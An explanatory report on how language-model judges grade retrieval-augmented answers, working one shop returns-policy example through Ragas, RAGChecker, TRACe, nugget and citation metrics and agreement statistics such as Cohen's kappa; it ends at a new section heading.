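# How reliable are language models as judges of retrieval-augmented generation, and why do their verdicts lack transparent reasoning?

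## What does a language model do when it grades a retrieval-augmented answer?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions from documents that the system has just looked up, instead of from its training alone. Organisations use it where an answer has to follow a particular body of text, such as a shop's terms or a university's regulations. People once checked the answers, but another language model, which researchers call the judge, now does most of the checking. The judge receives an answer and material to check it against, and returns a score or a verdict, often with a written explanation. Anyone who relies on that result needs to know whether it is right and why the judge gave it.

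### From question to cited answer

Before any question arrives, the system cuts its documents into short passages and indexes them. When a user asks a question, a retriever picks the passages that best match it. In many systems a second model, the reranker, then reorders them and drops the weakest. The remaining passages go into a prompt with the question, and the answering model writes its reply from that prompt, often with a citation after each sentence.

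Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot, "Can I return what I bought, and when do I get my money back?" The retriever finds one passage: "Items may be returned within 30 days with a receipt; sale items are excluded." The chatbot answers, "You can return any item within 30 days, and the refund arrives in five days." The answer gives the correct 30-day limit, but it leaves out the receipt requirement, contradicts the rule on sale items, and adds a refund time that is not in the passage.

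Each stage can fail separately. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline like those companies run and sorted its errors into 16 types. One question, about a platform that a travel firm had launched, failed because the document was split into passages just after the sentence naming the platform. Another asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, and the retriever missed the passage with the reason because it used "the country" instead of the name. In a third case, the retriever found the passage giving a defendant's eight-year prison term, but the reranker placed it too low to reach the answering model. The answering model can also fail, as when it was given documents with nothing about a company's fundraising in December 2018 and replied that the company had raised no funds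 that month.

No single stage causes most errors. *FAIR-RAG* (2025), an analysis of a system that retrieves in several rounds, traced 32.5% of errors to retrieval and 31.0% to an answering model that answered wrongly despite having the right evidence. A developer therefore learns little about what to repair from one overall grade for the answer.

### Why the grading went to a model

Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words an answer shares with a reference answer written in advance. They are fast and consistent, but *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) explains that they measure surface overlap and miss much of what matters in open-ended text. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives the example of "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris serves as France's capital", which carry the same information in different words.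 The opposite case is worse for a returns policy, because a wrong answer such as "Sale items are included" can share all but one of its words with the true rule.

Newer metrics compare embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, and handle paraphrase better. But Mehta, Ojo and Curry (2026), in *Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system*, found that even BERTScore, an embedding metric and one of the best performers in their tests, failed on altered numbers and flipped negations. Such errors would send a customer to the shop on day 40 with a sale item.

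People catch such errors, but human grading is slow and expensive. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) covers 45 submissions on 36 topics from the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running evaluation exercise backed by the US standards institute NIST. That is about 1,600 answers, each with citations to check. Commey estimates, very roughly, that grading a thousand items takes people several days and costs more than $1,000, while a language model judge takes a few hours and costs $10 to $50. *RAGXplain* (2025) reports an even lower cost of about $3.50 for scoring 500 examples in minutes, with seven model calls for each.

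A language model's grade is less transparent than a ROUGE score, which anyone can reproduce by counting shared words by hand. Mehta and colleagues compared the main RAG grading frameworks and found that those that assessed meaning in more depth also relied more on a language model and were harder to inspect.

### What goes in and what comes out

Mechanically, a judge does what every language model does, which is to continue a text. Gu and colleagues write the operation as

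E ← P_LLM(x ⊕ C)

where x is the material to grade, C is the surrounding context (chiefly the instructions), ⊕ joins the two into one prompt, P_LLM is the model's probability distribution over possible continuations, and E is the evaluation that comes out. In practice a developer fills a template, the model generates a continuation piece by piece, and a short program extracts the score from it. Unless the developer splits the task up, there is no separate step in which anything looks up "five days" in the passage and fails to find it.

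*RAGtifier* (2025), a study of systems for a RAG competition, gives its judge the question, the generated answer, the retrieved passages, a reference answer, the document passage that the reference answer is based on, and a rubric describing what each score means. Groundedness, which the prompt calls faithfulness, is −1 if no part of the answer has support, 0 if some parts do, and 1 if all do. Correctness is −1 for an incorrect answer, 0 for no answer, 1 for a correct answer that includes irrelevant material, and 2 for one that is correct and relevant throughout.

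On that rubric, the shop's answer earns a 0 for groundedness. Its correctness score is harder to predict because none of the described points fits an answer that has the deadline right and the exclusions wrong. The prompt describes both scales as continuous but requires integer scores, so the judge has to output an integer even when no description fits, and that integer doesn't show how the judge arrived at it.

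Other rubrics are stricter. In the grounding test from *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a single ungrounded claim makes the whole response "not accurate". The shop's answer would fail. Two judges could agree on every fact about the answer and still report different results because their developers wrote different rubrics.

Instead of grading one answer at a time, a judge can compare two answers and name the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models matched human preferences more closely when comparing pairs than when assigning scores. But the preferred answer may still be bad, and the preference depends on the criterion. For example, if the shop's answer were compared with "You can return full-price items within 30 days with a receipt," the second answer would easily win on groundedness but could lose on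 relevance, because it ignores half of the customer's question.

Developers must also decide whether to give the judge a reference answer. Es, James and colleagues (2023) designed *Ragas*, an early and influential framework, to work without one, on the grounds that people building a RAG system usually have no reference answers. This reference-free grading works on any question a user types, but the judge can check the answer only against the passages and what it learned in training. Reference-based grading gives the judge a standard from outside the system, but someone has to write that standard and keep it up to date.

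### The qualities under examination

Six qualities recur in the literature. The model grades each one by comparing a different pair of texts, and the shop's answer does well on some and badly on others.

| Quality | What the judge compares | The shop's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context relevance | The passages with the question | On topic, but nothing about refunds |
| Groundedness | The answer with the passages | "30 days" has support; "any item" contradicts the passage; "five days" has no support |
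| Answer relevance | The answer with the question | High: it addresses both halves |
| Correctness | The answer with a reference or the known facts | Wrong on sale items; the refund time could be true |
| Completeness | The answer with the information it ought to contain | No receipt, no exclusion |
| Citation support | Each sentence with the passage it cites | A citation to this passage would not back the refund time |

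The names in the table are less standard than they look. Es and colleagues use "context relevance" to mean focus, so the passages should contain as little as possible that the question does not need. The retrieval judge in *The RAT* (2026), a statistical model for RAG evaluation, instead assesses whether the documents are sufficient to answer the question. The shop's passage is well focused but does not contain enough to answer the question.

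The meaning of "correctness" varies even more. In *LiteRAG* (2026), the judge compares the answer with a reference. In *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026), the judge receives no reference and assesses correctness against the retrieved context, which is very close to assessing groundedness. A correctness score of 0.8 therefore means very little to someone who hasn't read the judge's prompt. Completeness can refer to the critical information in the source text, as in *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), or to a list of nuggets, the separate pieces of information that a good answer should contain. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, use nuggets for completeness and check citation support separately, sentence by sentence.

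The most important distinction is between groundedness and correctness, because an answer can have either one without the other. Commey describes a system that retrieves a text on the side effects of aspirin and answers with three effects from the text, then adds that aspirin helps prevent heart attacks in some patients. The added remark is true but is not in the text. A groundedness judge should still mark it down, because the user cannot verify it from the sources and because a model that answers from memory will sometimes be wrong. The shop's five-day refund may be another claim that is true but ungrounded.

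An answer can also be grounded but wrong if the passage itself is wrong. Suppose the shop cut its returns period to 14 days last month and nobody replaced the old page in the index. An answer that repeats the 30-day rule is then fully grounded, but it will mislead customers. Its citation will also be correct. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a wrong answer can correctly cite a document containing false information. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a benchmark on Canadian case law, states that its groundedness metric measures whether the evidence supports an answer, not whether the answer is right in law.

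The gap between groundedness and correctness also appears in ordinary use. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes an assistant that answers students' questions about policy. Human raters scored its answers on a scale from 0 to 2, and the averages were 1.63 for groundedness but only 1.24 for correctness.

An answer can also be grounded but useless. A model asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter might reply that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue, which no document is likely to contradict. *The FACTS Leaderboard* uses this example to explain why its judges also disqualify responses that don't address the request. Without that check, a system could raise its groundedness score by saying as little as possible.

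Checking citation support can show that the cited passage backs the sentence, but not that the answering model used the passage to write it. Wallat and colleagues found that in up to 57% of cases, the model they tested appeared to have attached a citation to something it would have written anyway.

### Repeatability and validity

Repeatability is whether a judge gives the same verdict when it grades the same input again, and language models do not guarantee it. Commey notes that outputs can vary slightly with the hardware's arithmetic and the way a server batches requests, even at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from the choice of words. One remedy is to grade each response several times. In its test of factual recall, *The FACTS Leaderboard* averages three grades from its judge for each response.

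Validity is whether the verdicts track the quality they are supposed to measure. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) take the distinction between reliability and validity from measurement theory in the social sciences, where random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity. Averaging three grades reduces random error but doesn't correct a judge that overlooks missing exclusions every time.

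In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare a judge that is merely stable to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They consider a judge valid only if its verdict stays the same when an edit leaves the quality being judged unchanged, and changes when even a small edit alters that quality. In the shop's answer, rewording "you can return" as "you may bring back" should not change the groundedness verdict. Changing "any item" to "any full-price item" removes a contradiction with the passage, so the verdict should change if the judge's scale is fine enough.

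Their experiment tested seven judges on a related task, deciding whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. With each judge set to be at least 90% stable under harmless edits, verdicts stayed the same in 94.5% of the cases where they should have, but changed in only 31.9% of the cases where they should have. The judges were better at detecting edits that broadened a claim than edits that made it sound more certain. If the pattern carries over to RAG, a judge has a fair chance of catching an error like "any item", but would tend to miss a change from "refunds usually arrive in five days" to "refunds arrive in five days".

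A reader could catch some of these misses if the judge gave reasons, but developers often instruct it not to. The prompts in *The RAT* allow only a "Yes" or a "No" with no explanation, *RAGtifier* accepts only the scores, and the relevance prompt that Upadhyay and colleagues print tells the model to leave out its reasoning. Es and colleagues did ask for a brief explanation, called a rationale, before each verdict. The model generates this text by the same process as the score, and the rationale is faithful only if it names the factors that determined the verdict. A judge might write "sale items are excluded" beside a low mark for the shop's answer when something else, such as the answer's brevity, lowered the mark.

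## How do the main grading methods turn an answer into a score?

Grading methods differ mostly in how much of the grading they assign to one model call. A developer can ask the judge for a number, or ask it many small questions and have a program compute the score from the replies. Breaking the task up produces intermediate results that a person can check, but the score depends on how the method splits the text and which total it divides by. Three current methods give the shop's answer 0.33, 0.5 and 0.5, and the two scores of 0.5 measure different things.

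### Asking for the score outright

The holistic method uses one call for each quality, in which the judge receives a definition of the quality and returns a number. Es and colleagues wrote prompts of this kind in 2023 as a baseline for Ragas. For groundedness, they told the judge to penalise any claim that it could not deduce from the context and to give a score from 0 to 10. They did not specify how many points to deduct for each such claim. A judge could reasonably give the shop's answer a 3, because the context supports one claim in three, or a 1, because telling customers that they can return sale items is a serious mistake.

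More detailed instructions don't necessarily make a score easier to interpret. In the passage-grading prompt from Upadhyay and colleagues, the judge receives a user's request broken into sub-topics. A passage that covers one sub-topic in detail earns a 2, two or three sub-topics earn a 3, and four or more earn a 4. The judge should then subtract 1 if the passage contains some irrelevant material, or 2 if it contains a lot. A final score of 2 can therefore mean one sub-topic with no irrelevant material, two or three with some, or four or more with a lot. The prompt tells the judge to output only the final score, so nobody can check whether or how it did the arithmetic.

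Ragas itself now includes a holistic metric, described on the *Nvidia Metrics* page of its documentation. A model rates the answer against a reference under two separate prompts, giving 0 for an inaccurate answer, 2 for a partial match and 4 for an exact one. A program rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averages them. The shop's answer would presumably get a 2 under both prompts, for a score of 0.5, and an answer with only the receipt missing would probably score the same.

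Es and colleagues compared their holistic baseline, a 0-to-10 score, with the claim-by-claim method described next, using questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. Given two answers, the claim-by-claim method picked the one that people considered more grounded 95% of the time, compared with 72% for the 0-to-10 score. The judge was a GPT-3.5 model, so the result describes an older model. The test was also easy, because the answering model had seen the Wikipedia text for only one of the two answers. When the holistic judge gave both answers the same score, the researchers picked a winner at random, so some of the gap may come from the coarse scale rather than poor judgement.

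### Ragas and the share of supported claims

For groundedness, which Ragas calls faithfulness, the original method makes two calls. In one, the judge receives the question and the answer and turns each sentence of the answer into one or more short statements. In the other, it receives those statements with the retrieved passages, and writes a brief explanation and a Yes or No for each statement. A program then computes

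F = |V| / |S|

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number that the judge marked Yes.

The shop's answer contains three claims: the returns period is 30 days, any item qualifies, and the refund arrives in five days. The passage supports only the 30-day period, so groundedness is 1/3.

The procedure has barely changed since 2023. The Ragas page *Faithfulness* gives the same steps and formula, though a small classifier that the company Vectara trained to detect unsupported text can do the checking step instead. In the page's example, an answer says Einstein was born in Germany on 20 March 1879, but the passage gives the date as 14 March. The judge splits the answer into one statement about the place and one about the date. It accepts only the statement about the place, so the answer scores 0.5.

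If the judge had kept that sentence whole, the score would have been 0. The score for the shop's answer also depends on how the judge splits it. The answer scores 0/2 when split into two statements, one for each half of the sentence, because "You can return any item within 30 days" fails on the sale items. It scores 2/4 when split into four, with "Customers can return items" as a separate statement. Every verdict is correct in each case, but the score ranges from 0 to 0.5.

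The score also depends on how the method treats claims that the passages neither support nor contradict. The *Faithfulness Metric* in DeepEvalEx, a port of the evaluation library DeepEval, counts them as faithful. Counting the five-day refund claim this way doubles the answer's score from 1/3 to 2/3, although both libraries call the result faithfulness.

Another weakness is that Ragas gives every statement the same weight. An error that sends a customer to the shop with a sale item lowers the score no more than a wrong opening time. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) argues for taking importance into account. And if an answer contains no checkable statements, the score can't be calculated, because it would mean dividing by zero.

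Ragas measures answer relevance in a more roundabout way. The judge reads the answer and writes questions that it would fit, three by default. An embedding model turns these questions and the user's own question into vectors, and a program averages their similarities:

AR = (1/N) × Σ cos(E_gi, E_o)

Here E_o is the vector for the user's question, E_gi is the vector for the i-th generated question, and N is the number of generated questions. The function cos gives the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The idea is that if an answer addresses a question, a reader should be able to reconstruct the question from the answer alone.

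In Ragas' example for *Response Relevancy*, a user asks where France is and what its capital is, and the answer says only that France is in western Europe. The questions generated from that answer are all about location, which lowers the average. The shop's answer would score well, because it leads naturally to a question about returns and refund times. It would score about as well if it promised the refund in five minutes, because the calculation doesn't check the answer against the passages or the facts.

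The scores are also hard to interpret on their own. On the same page, a direct answer giving the date of the first Super Bowl scores 0.917, so a developer can't assume that a score below 1 indicates a fault. In AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, a reimplementation of the metric, the score becomes 0 if the judge flags every generation as noncommittal, so an assistant that honestly says it doesn't know can score 0 for relevance.

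Two further metrics grade the retriever. For context precision, the judge decides whether each passage is useful, and a program computes

CP = Σ (Precision@k × v_k) / (number of useful passages)

where v_k is 1 if the passage at rank k is useful and 0 if it isn't, and Precision@k is the share of useful passages among the first k. Ragas' *Context Precision* uses a question about the location of the Eiffel Tower, with one passage about the tower and another about the Brandenburg Gate. With the tower first, the score is 1. With the tower second, Precision@2 is 1/2, there is one useful passage, and the score is 0.5. The metric is about order much more than clutter. Nine useless passages after the useful one would still leave the score at 1.

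To decide whether a passage is useful, the judge compares it with a reference answer or, if there isn't one, with the system's own answer. Without a reference, if an outdated passage led to a wrong answer, the judge is likely to count the passage as useful because it matches that answer.

Context recall is about whether the retriever found everything it should have, and it always requires a reference answer. The judge splits the reference into claims and checks each against the passages:

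CR = (reference claims that the passages support) / (all reference claims)

The example in Ragas' *Context Recall* accidentally shows how this can fail. The reference is "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris," and the only retrieved passage is "Paris is the capital of France." The passage doesn't mention the tower, so recall should be 0, but the printed result is 1.0. Perhaps the judge, a small OpenAI model, supplied the tower's location from its training. A developer relying on that score would conclude that retrieval had worked.

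The 2023 paper measured context relevance instead of these two retrieval metrics. The score is the number of sentences the judge extracts as necessary to answer the question, divided by the total number retrieved. Es and colleagues found context relevance the hardest of their three qualities to grade, because the model struggled to pick out the crucial sentences, especially from long passages.

Ragas (2025) released version 0.4.0 on 3 December 2025. Ragas' *Migration from v0.3 to v0.4* lists more than 20 metrics carried over to the new version, including all those above, and each now returns its score with an optional written reason. Developers can also rewrite the judge's instructions and examples. The page says that examples from the developer's own field improve accuracy by 10–20%, but it doesn't present a test. So two teams that report a Ragas faithfulness score may have used different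 prompts as well as different models.

The core metrics are also available outside the original library. *ragR* (2026), a package for the programming language R, implements faithfulness, answer relevance, context precision and context recall, and Databricks offers Ragas scorers in its evaluation software.

### RAGChecker and the reference answer

Ragas faithfulness can't tell a developer whether an unsupported claim is true. Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGChecker*, bring in a reference answer and compare three texts with one another: the answer, the reference and the passages. One model call extracts the claims from a text. A checker then decides whether another text entails each claim, meaning that the claim follows from it. The overall measures are

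precision = (answer claims that the reference entails) / (all answer claims)

recall = (reference claims that the answer entails) / (all reference claims)

and F1, the harmonic mean of the two.

Suppose the shop's manager writes this reference: "You can return items within 30 days with a receipt, except sale items, and refunds arrive in five days." Two of the three claims in the chatbot's answer, the 30 days and the five days, are now correct, so precision is 2/3. The reference contains four claims, and the answer omits the receipt requirement and the sale-item exclusion, so recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.57.

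The remaining measures are meant to locate the fault. In the table, a "wrong" claim is one that the reference doesn't entail, and a relevant passage is one that contains at least one reference claim.

| Measure | Definition | The shop's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim recall | Share of reference claims found in the passages | 3/4 |
| Context precision | Share of passages that are relevant | 1/1 |
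| Faithfulness | Share of answer claims found in the passages | 1/3 |
| Context utilization | Of the reference claims found in the passages, the share that the answer also contains | 1/3 |
| Relevant noise sensitivity | Share of answer claims that are wrong and found in a relevant passage | 0 |
| Irrelevant noise sensitivity | Share of answer claims that are wrong and found in an irrelevant passage | 0 |
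| Hallucination | Share of answer claims that are wrong and found in no passage | 1/3 |
| Self-knowledge | Share of answer claims that are right but found in no passage | 1/3 |

A developer can see two separate problems from these numbers. The retriever missed the refund time, and the answering model used only one of the three relevant points it was given. If refunds took ten days and the reference said so, the five-day claim would count as hallucination instead of self-knowledge, and precision would fall to 1/3, but faithfulness would not change.

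Ru and colleagues tested eight systems on 4,162 questions from ten domains, using the open-weight model Llama 3 70B as both extractor and checker. Average faithfulness ranged from 87.9% to 95.9%, but average precision was only 52.1% to 62.0%. In the system with the highest F1, 32.4% of the claims came from the retrieved passages but were wrong according to the reference answer, while 5.7% were wrong and came from no passage. Checking only groundedness would therefore have missed most of the wrong claims.

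Those figures overstate how much of the text was false, however, because precision can also be low when an answer contains correct information that the reference lacks. If the chatbot correctly adds the address for returns and the reference doesn't include it, the address counts as wrong. GPT-4 also wrote part of the reference material, expanding short answers into long ones for six of the ten domains.

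The diagnostic measures still help show what a change to the system does. When Ru and colleagues increased the number of retrieved passages from 5 to 20, the retriever found much more of the necessary information (claim recall rose from 61.5% to 77.6%), but the answers improved only slightly (F1 rose from 51.7% to 53.4%). Noise sensitivity also rose, from 34.0% to 35.4%.

They also had people compare 280 pairs of answers. RAGChecker's scores correlated with the annotators' overall preferences at 0.62, compared with 0.48 for the best rival metric and 0.70 between annotators. *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering* (2025) grades its pipelines with RAGChecker's precision, recall and F1, and Mehta and colleagues single out the framework for its thorough coverage of both the retriever and the answering model. Like any reference-based method, it requires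 someone to write the reference answers.

### TRACe and the marked-up passage

Friel, Belyi and Sanyal (2024), in *RAGBench*, propose a set of diagnostic measures that needs no reference answer. They call it TRACe, for utilization, relevance, adherence and completeness. The judge marks the parts of the retrieved text that are useful for the question, R, and the parts that the answer draws on, U. It also identifies which sentences of the answer have support. If d is all the retrieved text and Len is a measure of length, then

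relevance = Len(R) / Len(d)

utilization = Len(U) / Len(d)

completeness = Len(R ∩ U) / Len(R)

where R ∩ U is the text that is both useful and used. Adherence is groundedness as a yes or no, and a single unsupported part makes it a no.

The scores are more informative in combination than separately. Low relevance together with low utilization suggests that the retriever fetches too much, while low utilization by itself suggests that the answering model overlooks text it was given. High utilization with low completeness means that the model built its answer from the wrong parts of the text.

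The shop's answer fails on adherence. Its other scores depend on the unit used to measure length. Friel and colleagues count sentences, though they acknowledge that other units may suit other uses. The shop's passage is one relevant sentence, and the answer draws on it, so relevance, utilization and completeness are all 1, even though the answer omits the receipt and the exclusion. If the developer counts words instead, all 14 words of the passage are relevant and the answer uses the first seven, so utilization and completeness fall to 0.5. The missing refund time doesn't affect completeness in either case, because that score covers only what the retriever found.

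Here too, the judge infers that the answering model "used" a passage because the passage resembles the answer. The model may have produced the same sentence without the passage, as Wallat and colleagues found with citations.

GPT-4 labeled the benchmark's 100,000 examples. On questions about a Jeep owner's manual, it agreed with human labels for adherence 93% of the time. On 40 examples that the researchers labeled themselves, its accuracy was 94% for utilization but only 78% for relevance. The judges they then tested against GPT-4's labels also generally made larger errors on relevance than on utilization. The researchers attribute this to relevance being harder to judge, since it requires working out the right answer and then finding which parts of the text lead to it, while utilization only requires comparing two texts.

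Friel and colleagues trained a small model to do the grading, an approach also used in ARES, another early framework. Their model computes all four measures in one pass. They tested how well it detected ungrounded answers using AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen grounded answer above a randomly chosen ungrounded one, with 0.5 as chance. Across 12 datasets, the small model scored between 0.64 and 0.87, and Ragas with GPT-3.5 scored between 0.52 and 0.70. But GPT-4 had labelled both the training and the test examples, so the small model could learn patterns in GPT-4's labels during training, an advantage Ragas lacked. Mehta and colleagues still list TRACe among the main frameworks in 2026, but object that Friel and colleagues tested it only on their own dataset.

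### Nuggets and strict vital recall

Nugget grading dates from the question-answering track of TREC 2003, when human assessors listed what a good answer should contain. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) describes the AutoNuggetizer, which uses language models to write these lists. Each nugget is a fact, and an assessor must be able to decide whether a response contains it. A good response must include the vital nuggets, while "okay" nuggets are worth having but not necessary.

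Upadhyay and colleagues describe the fully automatic version that ran at TREC 2025:

1. Models grade the retrieved documents for relevance, and every document that is at least related to the request goes forward.
2. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Qwen3 Thinking 32B and GPT-OSS 120B) each extract candidate nuggets, and GPT-4.1 merges the lists and removes duplicates.
3. The AutoNuggetizer labels each nugget as vital or okay.
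4. GPT-4.1 reads an answer together with the list of nuggets and marks each nugget as having full, partial or no support in the answer.
5. A program computes strict vital recall.

The formula is

strict vital recall = (vital nuggets with full support) / (all vital nuggets)

"Strict" means partial support earns no credit. In one of their examples, an answer about sport and society is graded on three vital nuggets. It fully supports the nugget about unequal pay for athletes and partially supports the other two, about business interests and national pride at international events. Its strict vital recall is therefore 1/3. If partial support were worth half a point, the score would be 2/3.

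In the shop example, suppose the list labels the 30-day window and the sale-item exclusion as vital nuggets and the receipt as an okay one. The answer fully supports only the window, so its strict vital recall is 1/2. If the model had labelled the receipt vital too, the score would be 1/3. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* uses a variant called "All Strict", which counts okay nuggets too and would also give 1/3.

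The formula has no penalty for false statements, so the invented refund time doesn't lower the shop's score. Contradicting the rule on sale items earns the same score as leaving it out. The nuggets also come from the retrieved documents, so if none of those documents contains the refund time, the list will have no nugget about it, and an answer could score 1 while ignoring half of the customer's question. People can edit the nuggets before grading or do the matching themselves, and TREC ran versions with both.

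### Citation support

Citation grading works on whole sentences. The judge gives a sentence a weight of 1 if the cited passage supports all of the information in it, 0.5 if the passage supports some of it, and 0 if it supports none. At TREC 2025, GPT-OSS 120B did this for the automatic evaluation. Upadhyay and colleagues compute two scores from the weights:

weighted precision = (sum of the weights) / (number of citations graded)

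weighted recall = (sum of the weights) / (number of sentences in the answer)

In one example, an answer has three sentences. The first has partial support from its citation, the second has full support, and the third has no citation. The support weights add up to 1.5. Precision divides this by the two sentences with citations, giving 0.75, and recall divides it by all three sentences, giving 0.5. Recall is needed because a system can get perfect precision by attaching a citation only to its safest sentence.

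The shop's answer is one sentence. If it cites the passage, both scores are 0.5, because the passage supports only part of the sentence. Splitting the same information into two sentences can lower the scores. If the chatbot had written "You can return any item within 30 days" and "The refund arrives in five days," and cited the passage after each, the first would get 0.5 and the second 0, so both scores would drop to 0.25.

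A sentence with nine supported details and one unsupported detail gets the middle grade, 0.5, and so does a sentence with one supported detail and nine unsupported ones. The scale has no grade for contradiction, so the false promise about sale items counts as one more unsupported part. TREC also grades a sentence against only the first passage it cites, so a sentence that correctly combines facts from two passages can get 0.5 even though the passages together fully support it.

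### One answer under three methods

The three scores for the shop's answer differ because each has a different denominator. Groundedness divides by the number of claims in the answer, strict vital recall by the number of facts the answer should contain, and citation support by the number of citations or sentences. The table shows how small edits to the answer affect the scores. It assumes that the judge makes no mistakes, splits the text as above, and finds a citation to the passage after every sentence.

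| Answer | Groundedness | Strict vital recall | Citation support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "You can return any item within 30 days, and the refund arrives in five days." | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| The same, with "except sale items" added | 2/3 | 2/2 | 0.5 |
| The same as the original, with "with a receipt" added | 2/4 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| The original without the refund | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| "You can return any item except sale items within 30 days." | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1 |

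Correcting the rule on sale items helps the customer more than any other single edit. It doubles groundedness and brings strict vital recall to its maximum, but citation support doesn't change, because the refund time still keeps the sentence at partial support. Adding the receipt requirement also helps the customer, but it raises only groundedness. Deleting the refund time raises groundedness too, because it removes an unsupported claim from the denominator. Strict vital recall stays at 1/2, since the refund time isn't on the list.

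The last answer in the table gets full marks from all three methods, but a customer who relies on it may arrive without a receipt and won't know when the money is coming. A stricter groundedness judge might mark the answer down because "within 30 days" holds only with a receipt, but the prompts that Es and colleagues published leave that decision to the model. RAGChecker's recall would be 2/4, revealing both omissions, if the manager had included the receipt and the refund time in the reference answer.

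## How is a judge checked against people, and which statistics mislead?

Groundedness, strict vital recall and citation support are all calculated from the judge's individual verdicts, which developers usually check against people's. They often report a single figure, such as "92% agreement with human labels", but a judge can reach that figure while missing most of the ungrounded answers.

### How a validation study runs

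A developer draws a sample of answers, ideally from the system that the judge will grade later. Two or more people label every answer without seeing each other's labels or the judge's. When their labels differ, they discuss the case or another person decides, which researchers call adjudication. The judge then grades the same answers, and a program compares the judge's labels with the people's final labels.

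In *MedConsultBench* (2026), a benchmark for medical chatbots, two board-certified clinicians label each case independently, using the same rubric that the judge receives. Many studies don't give people and judges the same rubric. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three papers that tested judges on SummEval, a collection of summaries with human grades. The human graders had compared five summaries at a time and rated their fluency from 1 to 5. The judges graded summaries singly or in pairs, on scales that ranged from 1 to 3 to 1 to 100, and one paper gave its judge no definition of fluency. Under those conditions, a judge and a person may disagree because they were doing different tasks.

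The developer also needs to know how often people agree with each other, because a judge can't match both people when they disagree. But that rate isn't comparable to the judge's agreement with adjudicated labels. Suppose two people each mislabel one answer in ten, independently and at random, and adjudication removes all their mistakes. Each person matches the adjudicated labels 90% of the time, but they match each other only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A judge that matches the adjudicated labels 88% of the time appears to beat the people's 82%, although it makes more mistakes than either of them. Comparing the judge with each person separately is fairer.

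### One judge and a hundred answers

Suppose people have labelled 100 of the shop chatbot's answers, and the judge has graded the same 100.

| | Judge: grounded | Judge: ungrounded | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People: grounded | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| People: ungrounded | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

Raw agreement is 92%, but most of that would occur even if nobody read the answers. If the people and the judge assigned their labels at random, keeping the same totals, both would choose "grounded" for 84.6% of answers (0.90 × 0.94) and "ungrounded" for 0.6% (0.10 × 0.06). They would agree 85.2% of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

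κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) = (0.92 − 0.852) / (1 − 0.852) ≈ 0.46

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. The judge's agreement is a little less than halfway from chance to perfect. The 93% that Friel and colleagues reported for GPT-4 on the Jeep manual is raw agreement, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the answers were grounded.

Even kappa doesn't show that the judge passed 6 of the 10 ungrounded answers, which is what the shop most needs to know. A developer also needs sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of ungrounded answers that the judge catches, here 4/10. Specificity is the share of grounded answers that it passes, here 88/90. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates sensitivity and specificity from items that both people and the judge have labelled. The sensitivity estimate here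 is very rough because it is based on only ten ungrounded answers.

The next table gives other common statistics for the same judge, and for a useless one that marks every answer as grounded.

| Statistic | What it measures | The shop's judge | Marks everything grounded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw agreement | Share of identical labels | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance, given how often each rater uses each label | 0.46 | 0 |
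| Krippendorff's alpha | How far disagreement falls below the level expected by chance | 0.46 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Agreement beyond chance, with a chance estimate meant for lopsided labels | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Matthews correlation | Correlation between two columns of yes-or-no labels | 0.48 | Undefined |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if labels were drawn at random from all raters' pooled labels. It works with more than two raters and with missing labels, and on a graded scale it can count small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

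Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, chance agreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of "grounded" labels. Here p is 0.92, so chance agreement is only 14.7%. AC2 extends the method to graded scales.

The Matthews correlation uses all four cells of the first table:

MCC = (4 × 88 − 2 × 6) / √(6 × 10 × 90 × 94) ≈ 0.48

The numerator multiplies the two kinds of correct verdict and subtracts the product of the two kinds of error. The denominator multiplies the row and column totals.

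AUROC and Kendall's tau need more than yes-or-no labels. AUROC, which Friel and colleagues used to test their small model, measures how well graded scores separate good answers from bad ones, regardless of the cut-off the developer later picks. Kendall's tau compares two rankings. In its simplest form, it is the number of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Because tau measures only order, a judge that scores every answer one point too low can still have a perfect tau.

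### When almost every answer is grounded

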